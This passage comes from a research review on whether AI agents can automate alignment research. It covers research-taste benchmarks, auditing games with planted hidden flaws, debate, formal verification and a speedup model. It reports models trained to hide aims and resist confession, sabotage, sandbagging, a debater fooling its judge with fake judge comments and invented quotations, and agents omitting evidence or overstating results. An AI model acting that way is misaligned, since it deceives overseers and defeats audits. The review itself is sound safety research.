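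Wen and colleagues' agents did better when they could plan their own work, partly because quick trials meant less time wasted on bad ideas. Agents can also find out why an attempt failed. If a training run collapses because its updates become too large, an agent can find the cause in the training logs, change a setting and try again, whereas an evolutionary search that uses only the final score may abandon the whole approach. These observations come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

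By the formula for repeated tries, making many more tries could replace judgement. Suppose an expert's chosen direction works out 20% of the time and an agent's only 2% of the time. Ten expert choices have an 89% chance of including at least one that works, and so do about 110 agent choices. A team of agents can run that many short experiments within days.

This works only if the attempts are really different. To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, and then calculated the entropy

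H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents working on nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If seven work on the same family and the other two each work on a different one, the entropy falls to 0.99 bits, about the same as for a team split evenly between two families. Entropy fell quickly in the team without starting suggestions. If the 110 choices in the example contained only two distinct ideas, the chance that at least one was good would be 4% instead of 89%.

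The argument also depends on a reliable verifier, such as Wen and colleagues' hidden labels. Without one, a team would need judgement to pick the two or so good results out of the 110.

### Searching for the concept itself

An older post on the forum LessWrong, *Brute force searching for alignment*, proposes using search to find a missing concept. It assumes that people have a fairly powerful AI that can safely optimise any goal they can write as a program. They choose a property, such as non-deceptiveness or corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from people), that they can illustrate with examples but can't define. They then build many small simulated worlds in which an agent needs that property to score well, and have the AI search for one short program that succeeds in all of them.

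One of the post's examples is an agent pursuing a goal it can't observe directly. The agent must produce as many blue blocks as possible in a world with mirrors, where it sees only its immediate surroundings and a reflection looks just like another block. The search is for a program too short to memorise each world, so the program must contain some general way of telling blocks from reflections. People would then read the program to try to understand the principle behind it, but would not trust or deploy it. Given a hundred two-player games, the same kind of search ought to rediscover minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

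According to the post, the plan works only if the property has a simple mathematical core that people would recognise when they saw it, that core carries over from toy worlds to real ones, and few simple tricks work only in the toy worlds. One reader doubted that corrigibility and non-deceptiveness have simple cores. Another comment suggested looking for a simpler part of the property instead, but raised the concern that the search might need an AI so advanced that people would have to solve the original problem before they could use it safely.

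Honesty is also harder to score than a count of blocks. The designer of the mirror world knows how many real blocks it contains, but to score honesty, the designer would need a program that recognises deception in each world. That is feasible in a game with a few fixed moves and gets harder as the worlds become more realistic. The plan still relies on insight, because a person has to read the winning program and recognise an important idea in it.

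### Who decides what to search for?

The opposing argument is that the most important decisions come before any search. Someone has to choose the question and the score, and a search guided only by that score can't show that the score measures the wrong thing. The search may also get stuck until someone rewrites the problem, as with the inequality that Gideoni and colleagues studied.

Agents that can reason about their task are somewhat less limited. Those in Arcadia Impact's backdoor run wrote harder tests once they had reached the maximum score. But a perfect score is an obvious sign that a test has become too easy, and there is no such sign when a score rises steadily but measures the wrong property.

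David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck in alignment is formalisation, the work of turning a vague concern into a precise question. The note, written to guide a team's research and funding, sorts research into four kinds:

- Specified execution, such as running a known test on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work within a field, such as working out what a feature inside a model represents.
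- Formalisation, such as defining deceptive alignment precisely enough that a test for it would measure the right thing.
- Strategic judgement, such as deciding which risks a field should work on.

A search can start only after someone has formalised the problem. For instance, researchers use "persona" for the character a model seems to adopt. Africa asks whether they should define a persona as a stable state the model tends to return to, a hidden variable that explains its behaviour, or a cluster in its internal activations. Each definition leads to a different measurement, so agents given different definitions would optimise different things. They might make excellent progress on all three without finding out which definition matters for safety.

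In March 2026, Africa expected agents to do nearly all execution of specified tasks within six to twelve months. For formalisation, Africa expected AI to be a useful sparring partner that might double a researcher's productivity, and expected no larger change for 18 months. The evidence for this is mostly experience. The team had not yet found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence "thin".

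Africa also tentatively expected AI to automate well-defined mathematics six to twelve months later than experimental machine learning. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis only eight months after the note appeared. Mathematicians had already stated that problem precisely, so the proof doesn't contradict the claim about formalisation, but it is a reason to be careful with forecasts about what AI can't do.

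The note allows that human intuition may look like a leap only because people can't see the steps, in which case taste might be "quite searchable" after all. A tool that quickly derived testable predictions from a proposed definition would also help, because researchers could then reject bad definitions by experiment. Some optimists Africa cites don't expect AI to acquire strategic judgement soon, but think that enough independent evidence about a model's safety could make such judgement largely unnecessary.

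### Can models pick the better proposal?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which safety projects are worth doing. They started with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, such as how to measure real robustness when a model passes its security benchmarks but still fails against new attacks. Baig and colleagues removed weak questions and added their own, for a total of 45. Claude then wrote three proposals for each question, 135 in all.

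Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each proposal. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% for researchers who felt strongly confident and no better than chance for the rest. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons where a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 comparisons. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen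 answers 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but the benchmark is too small to rank the models.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs, so better prompting might close part of the gap.

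Neither the researchers nor the models had long to think. The researchers averaged ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models typically wrote no more than a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per comparison. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that the time limit mattered. The researchers could also correct one another, while each model worked alone. The result therefore compares quick judgements by models with slightly less hurried ones by people, and is weak evidence of what either could do with a week.

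TASTE tests how well a model chooses a question and a plan for answering it. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the correct answer is only what one confident researcher preferred. A model that scored 100% would have learned to reproduce that preference, including any mistakes that researchers share.

In November, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between these models mean little. Still, the rerun gives no sign that the autumn's rapid progress in mathematics has carried over to choosing safety projects.

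### Does variety make up for judgement?

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether diversity can replace taste. They gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research, including code generation and automated research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with the papers that people published in the same areas in 2026.

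A language model summarised each paper and proposal under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The matching score is the share of entries in the human papers that also appeared in at least one similar proposal, with more weight on the kinds of entry that rarely match. Human papers don't match one another perfectly, so Zhong and colleagues scored the papers against each other to set the human level. On average, the agents reached 18% of that level.

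Greater variety did not bring the agents' proposals up to the human level. In the field of machine learning systems, one group of agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 received a range of topics and could read one another's earlier proposals. Its proposals were almost as varied as the human papers, scoring 81% for diversity against 85%, but they matched only 2.3% of the papers' content, compared with 13.6% for the human papers themselves. Making the groups up to 17 times larger improved the match rate at first, but it levelled off well below the human rate.

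An idea that nobody published in 2026 could still be a good idea that people overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to compare the AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper received the worst ratings, and the AI proposals overall trailed the papers most on expected success. This weakens the case that the agents were finding neglected opportunities, although experts may underrate unfamiliar ideas.

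The agents came closer to people in choosing problems than in proposing specific approaches. In these fields, they seem weaker at finding a promising approach than at finding a problem to work on. The study included several small, inexpensive models, and the best models might do better. It also tested only proposals, whereas agents that could run experiments would discover that many of their approaches did not work, which is what Wen and colleagues rely on.

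*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern in political science. Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. They judged separately how convincingly each design would answer its question and how much the answer would teach people.

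GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in only 9% of comparisons, but most leading models released in 2026 won more often than they lost. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, where circumstances happen to affect only some places or people, much as a planned experiment would. However, graders usually found the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's.

Hall and Myers are unsure how to interpret the second result, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. The models may be unable to identify what matters in politics, or experts may have no shared standard for a good question, in which case a search would have no stable target. TASTE had the same problem before its researchers talked to one another.

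### Would a bad experiment fail quickly?

The case for more attempts relies on bad ideas failing when someone tries them. That is reasonable for a training method that doesn't work, because it will score low. But a badly designed experiment can produce an impressive result that doesn't support the conclusion. For example, a new method may look good because the researcher compared it with a weak alternative, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Running more experiments of this kind produces more false successes.

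In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot such flaws in advance. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and reduced each to its hypothesis and experimental plan. The conference's reviewers had rated 641 of the papers sound and 458 unsound. Twelve models judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

On average, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals but only 36.2% of the sound ones. Two versions of GPT-5.4 rejected almost everything.

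The false-positive formula shows what this would mean for a search. Suppose that only 10% of an agent's proposals are sound:

| Judge | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Average model, standard instructions | 91.8% | 74.0% | 12% |
| Average model, strict instructions | 36.2% | 19.9% | 17% |
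| GPT-5.4, standard instructions | 74.6% | 35.4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instructions | 66.4% | 27.8% | 21% |

Even the best of these filters would leave about four unsound experiments for every sound one, so an automated researcher that relied on it would spend most of its time on experiments that could not support their conclusions.

The reviewers had read the full papers, so poor results may have influenced their ratings of the method. To allow for this, Ho and colleagues asked twelve machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and later ones may be more critical. The benchmark covers judging in advance which conclusions an experiment could support, which is one part of seeing what a result means.

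### Better judgement when the score is clear

Models do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model or expert designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Every attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

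Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgement by how much computing it saves:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time to reach the same score

If an expert finished with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reached that score after 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. The baseline for each problem was the best human attempt, and 24 experts took part in all. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

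Both sides had the same computing budget, so Opus 5.5 won by making better use of its experiments, not by running more of them. In this setting at least, the model seems to have good judgement. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months. The models' speed in reaching expert results has therefore improved faster than their ability to surpass those results.

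By this measure's definition, a researcher with twice the experimental taste gets the same benefit as one with twice the time on the same chip. Extra time is not interchangeable with extra chips, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. So a thousand agents working in parallel can't fully replace one that learns more from each experiment.

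Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their clear scores and quick feedback, and supplied both the problem and the score. TasteVal therefore measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results, but not whether it can choose a question. Near-chance scores on TASTE are compatible with the TasteVal result, because TASTE requires the model to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it, whereas in TasteVal a poor idea lowers the score within hours and the model can change its approach.

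### Inventing a method and finishing a project

A clear score doesn't guarantee that a search will find an important new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes an attempt to have models invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

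Of these tests, Epoch's comes closest to measuring whether a model can invent a concept. The models were given the question and could measure whether a method helped, but they didn't come up with an idea as good as the human one. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

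Claude and other models had produced original ideas in mathematics by the end of November, so Epoch's result doesn't show that models can't invent anything. It concerns a single method and a limited budget. Epoch also set a harder comparison than TasteVal, because it measured models against a discovery that had already proved valuable, while TasteVal measured them against individual experts with 40 hours of computing. But when a single attempt has only a tiny chance of finding the key idea, a few thousand dollars of experiments will usually miss it.

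The overstated write-ups point to a different weakness, in interpreting results. In July, Kirgis and colleagues examined this in a less controlled setting in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step and still not produce research that specialists accept. In both cases, the reviewers had worked on the same question and knew what a good answer should look like. An alignment team that asked agents a question no person had worked on would have no such reviewers.

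## Can reliable checks be built for alignment questions?

When nobody can check an answer directly, researchers can sometimes create a similar question whose answer they know, or break the original into smaller parts that people can judge. Alignment researchers are trying four approaches: planting flaws in models to see whether auditors find them, having AI systems argue in front of a judge, training agents on checkable research in the hope that the skill carries over to research that can't be checked, and proving safety properties mathematically. Each approach depends on an assumption that its own tests can't confirm.

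### Looking for planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw and to hide it. A second team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. The first team planted the flaw, so it can check whether the second team's answer is right.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. Their model had the aim of pleasing reward models, and they had trained it not to admit this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams found the aim.

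An AI agent can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer, which people can't do. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. The agent tended to stick to its early guesses and found the hidden aim in only 13% of runs. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs with a perfect verifier would do about as well (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%), so the additional agents probably repeated one another's mistakes or found answers that the combining step missed. The researchers also developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

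Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training some versions on example conversations and others on invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods.

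An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. The agent did much worse on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then explicitly penalised for confessing, averaging 22.2% across all tools.

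Allowing ten guesses is generous, since nobody could tell the auditor of a real model which guess was right. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents had more trouble thinking of the right hypothesis than checking it. In one case, the planted behaviour was writing expected test answers directly into code. An interpretability tool pointed to features about the format of programming-competition problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A search that proposed more varied hypotheses might therefore help.

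These success rates matter when an audit finds nothing. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and their audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find 58% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If it would find only 22%, the chance is still 8%. The auditors could tell which figure applies only if they knew which planted flaws a naturally occurring flaw would resemble.

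In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a process closer to the one Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly, but the agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

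The agent had usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left the incriminating examples out of its summary, and averaging them with thousands of other results obscured them. The saboteurs were also relatively easy to detect because nobody had trained them to conceal what they were doing.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025), a team of auditors investigated ten models, but testing them from the outside was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Some methods that examined the models' internal workings looked promising afterwards, but by then the auditors knew which models were sandbagging, so this is much weaker evidence than a successful blind test.

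### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

How easily auditors find a planted flaw depends heavily on the training method used to plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but the success of four interpretability tools still varied widely with the training method.

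One method mixed the quirk into the model's original training on human preferences, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. These quirks were often harder to find than those added afterwards. Quirks that a model learned by imitating another model were harder still to find. Apart from these patterns, no ranking of the methods held across quirks, tools and models.

Planting a flaw can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that an existing set of flawed models averaged 86% of the original model's chat quality and scored only 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The researchers then retrained 80 of them with a less damaging method. One tool, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

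A damaged test model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, and obvious traces left by training can make it look better, so researchers can't correct for this with a single discount. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results from Petri, the auditing tool used in Chen and colleagues' study, can also depend on the context the auditor receives.

There is some evidence that automated auditing works on behaviour that nobody planted. Bricken and colleagues' agent found that conversations with Claude 4 could drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But this behaviour was visible in transcripts, so finding it is weak evidence that the agent could find an aim that a model was hiding.

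### Splitting a claim into parts

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to make a hard judgement easier rather than create a question with a known answer. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Ideally, each debater exposes the other's mistakes in a form the judge can check.

Suppose one system claims that a new training method made a model more honest. It might divide this into three smaller claims:

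1. The model's honesty score rose after training.
2. The training data contained none of the test questions.
3. The test measures honesty, rather than general caution.

The opposing system has to refute only one of the smaller claims. If it attacks the claim that no training example repeats a test question, it can point to one that does, and the judge can compare the two texts without studying the rest of the experiment. Splitting every claim into three, six levels deep, produces 729 claims at the bottom level, but the judge may need to check only the one in dispute.

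The third claim is harder to settle in this way, because experts may still disagree about what a test measures after they break the question down. Splitting the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues think it is still unclear how often this is true in alignment research.

Debate can also fail when every part has a clear answer. A dishonest debater might construct an argument with a thousand steps, one of them false, without either side knowing where the mistake is. The opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the false step. If the opponent picks a different step, the judge can't tell the flawed argument from a sound one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

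*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a partial solution, in which one debater divides up the claim and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. The second debater therefore no longer has to locate the exact mistake. But the method works only when tiny changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. If a thousand independent steps each have a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37%. At 99.99% per step, it is 90%. The method has to exclude arguments this sensitive, even though some of them are correct.

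The answers also have to be combined, and checking each one correctly does not settle the overall risk, as in the example of the ten studies. Suppose a safety assessment depends on ten claims, and the judge correctly gives each a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 60% if the claims are independent, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 95% depending on how their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine such answers.

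One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. These would be scored by how accurately a second agent could predict the original research's conclusions from them alone. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace. But a faithful condensation would preserve any mistake that ran through the original research.

### How debate works with real judges

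Debate has had mixed results in experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

In experiments with 507 people, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were not experts, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

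People's final accuracy was still modest, since random guessing would have been right half the time. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Model judges were less consistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

Adding more model judges did not significantly improve group accuracy. One likely reason is that they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated judgements by models in the Qwen3 family. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

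effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With an error correlation of 0.95, nine judges provide about as much information as 1.05 independent judges. Using judges from different model families did not make their errors independent.

A critic also needs to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues found that debate between already trained models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers (cited in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). Kenton and colleagues instead trained their models to debate.

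The researchers used mathematics questions with known answers but withheld the answers during debate training. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the solution was correct. The first copy received a higher reward when the judge accepted its solution, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers compared this with training without a critic.

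Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell even as the reward rose.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the 4.7-point gap.

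Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying high after its peak. Without correct answers, a team would not know when to stop training.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials it wrote increasingly long criticisms and won almost every debate, until the researchers imposed a word limit. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations and accused the other model of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will usually learn to exploit current judges unless the rules restrict them. The researchers could confirm that the word limit worked because they had the correct answers. A team working on a fuzzy alignment question couldn't confirm this, and a limit short enough to prevent bluffing might also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

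In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise correct solutions, but it improved slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. A stronger critic will not be enough if the judge can't understand or accept a good argument.

### From checkable research to harder questions

AI developers could also train agents on questions that people can score and rely on the skill carrying over to questions that people can't. Some developers expect broad training on checkable tasks to have this effect. For instance, models already write well, although nobody has an exact formula for good writing.

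Bowkis and colleagues think the writing example is weak evidence. People can usually recognise good writing, so developers can train models directly on those judgements. People are much less reliable at judging what an experiment reveals about a future AI. Results on choosing safety projects were also near chance in November, soon after major advances in mathematics, which is another reason to doubt that progress on checkable problems transfers automatically.

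Researchers can use finished projects to measure transfer. They choose a project that ended after a model's training data was collected, give an agent the project's early notes, code and meeting records, and ask it to continue. They can then compare its work with the original team's result. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest training agents on several proxy tasks and using finished projects to see which kind of training transfers best.

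Some existing tests use part of this design. Epoch AI asked models to rediscover a recent training method, and Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with papers published later. Both found a large gap between models and people. But they tested abilities the models already had and didn't compare kinds of training, so they don't show which kind would best prepare an agent for alignment research.

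Finished projects also go out of date as tests. If a model's training data runs up to last month, it may include the answer to a project completed last year. Using older models makes more projects available, but the results may not apply to newer models.

Finished research has a more basic limitation, which is that it contains only questions somebody has answered. Suppose an agent is right about 90% of those questions but only 50% of the questions nobody can settle. It would score about 90% on a test built from finished projects, and adding more projects would only make that figure more precise. Researchers could compare the agent's answers to the unsettled questions with experts' opinions, but experts may share the agent's mistakes.

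Another partial test uses tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Researchers could see whether an oversight method helps non-experts reach the experts' answers. They could also have one team hide errors in research papers and ask another to find them with AI assistance. That would test how well people review automated research, although planted errors have the same weakness as planted flaws in models.

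To rely confidently on transfer, developers would need either a theory that predicts when a skill will carry over or a way to check the agent's work on the harder task. Checking that work would again require debate or some other form of scalable oversight.

### What can a proof guarantee?

A formal proof can cover cases that no test has tried. Many safety claims are that something will never happen, such as a program sending data outside a secure system. A million successful runs would not prove such a claim, because a single later violation would disprove it. A formal proof can establish the claim if someone has stated it and described the system precisely enough.

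Some properties of neural networks already fit this description. *TorchLean* (2026) provides tools for defining, running and verifying networks in Lean. A typical robustness guarantee says that small changes to an input can't change the network's answer:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the answer for x′ is the same as for x

Here x is the original input, x′ is an altered version, and ε is the largest change allowed. This could guarantee, for example, that slight changes to the pixels of one photograph won't alter its label, but not that the label is correct.

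The software around an AI system may be a more practical target for reliable checks. Engineers can precisely define which files an agent may read or which actions need a person's approval, but they have no comparable definition of manipulation. Proving that an agent can't use a forbidden connection would limit the harm it could do, even if nobody could establish its intentions.

Search can be useful for these narrower tasks. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a system that searches for protocols that let groups of computers agree on the order of operations. Human experts define in advance the safety property a protocol must have. The agent proposes a protocol, describes it in Lean and tries to prove that it has the property, using Lean's error messages to improve the proof. But if the agent's description differs from the protocol people run, the proof may establish little about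 the real system.

*FVSpec* (2026) refers to two projects that are more ambitious. Safeguarded AI is a programme of the UK research funder ARIA, and guaranteed safe AI is a framework that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Both face the problem of describing the world accurately enough for a guarantee to matter.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) tries to state alignment itself in Lean. It contains a machine-checked version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which an agent whose preferences satisfy certain rules behaves as if it were maximising a numerical score, called utility. The paper defines alignment as a relation between an agent's preferences and human values. To apply this to a real model, researchers would still have to specify those values and show that the model's behaviour fits the definition, because the theorem does neither.

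A proof about alignment may establish the wrong statement, as can happen in mathematics. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of an AI that tries to formalise 3/2 = 1.5 but may accidentally use whole-number division, in which case Lean will accept a proof that 3/2 = 1. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a property such as honesty has no formal statement that experts agree on.

Bugs in the proof checker are a further risk. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that AI-assisted testing found several in Lean. An OpenAI agent found two ways to use one of them to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers have fixed these bugs.

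A valid proof about a program does not check its own assumptions about the system that runs the program. FVSpec cites a blogger who found a memory error while testing lean-zip, a verified file-compression library. The error was in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

### What a search could optimise

The approaches would give a search different targets and leave different decisions to people:

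| Approach | What a search could improve | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Tools for finding known flaws | Whether a natural flaw would leave similar evidence |
| Debate | Answers that survive criticism | Whether the judge is reliable and how to combine the claims |
| Checkable research | Agents' performance on finished projects | Whether the skill carries over to unsettled questions |
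| Formal proof | Programs with a precisely stated property | Whether the statement and system description match reality |

Formal proof can withstand the most search pressure because a sound checker does not become less accurate as it checks more candidates. But formal proof covers few of the questions alignment researchers care about. Debate could cover many more, but a search that trains the debaters also trains them to exploit the judge.

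Planted flaws are probably the most practical target for improving auditing tools now. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposes measuring progress by how much new tools improve an auditing agent's results on standard tests. This would give alignment researchers a clear score like those that other areas of machine learning already have.

The AuditBench results suggest that such tests should include flaws planted by methods the tool developers have not seen. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on models with one kind of training against confession. When the planted behaviour came from invented documents, tools that examined the models' internal workings raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models with that training, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on models with a second kind. The second group may simply have been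 harder to audit, but testing only on the first would have made the tools look more reliable than they were.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a reply to Marks that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, and that a score based on old descriptions can't compare new ones. The objection is strongest for flaws that nobody has thought of. A benchmark can help agents find more examples of hidden loyalty or sabotage, but someone has to recognise a new kind of flaw before anyone can plant it as a test.

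## Does alignment fall behind when capability research speeds up?

AI agents can run alignment experiments as quickly as capability experiments. But if people still have to recognise new kinds of flaws and decide what the results mean, alignment research will speed up less than capability research. How dangerous that is depends on how much alignment work researchers must finish before someone builds a model that needs it.

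### A bottleneck model

Suppose agents can do a share f of a research project s times faster than people, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that agents can't take over limits how much they can speed up a project. If agents work 20 times faster and can take over 90% of a capability project, the project speeds up 6.9 times. If they can take over only half of an alignment project, it speeds up 1.9 times. These shares are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

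| Share of the work agents can do | Agents 5 times faster | Agents 20 times faster | Agents infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |

When people do half of the work, making the agents infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup only from 1.9 to 2. Expanding the agents' share from 50% to 70%, without making them faster, would raise it to 3. A reliable automatic check for something people now judge by hand could therefore help alignment more than a much faster agent.

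Alignment research can move more slowly than capability research, as long as it is good enough by the time a dangerous model arrives. Suppose that without AI's help, capability researchers would take 24 months to build such a model, and alignment researchers would take 12 months to learn how to make it safe. If AI speeds up capability research 6.9 times and alignment research 1.9 times, the model arrives after 3.5 months and the alignment work takes 6.3 months, so it finishes almost three months late instead of a year early. If the alignment work had needed only six months without AI, it would now take just over three and be ready in time.

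The formula also treats the amount of work as fixed. More capable models may fail in new ways, which would add to the alignment work, or agents may find a method that makes much of it unnecessary. The formula may be too pessimistic in assuming that extra work by agents can't make up for a shortage of human judgement.

### How much has capability research sped up?

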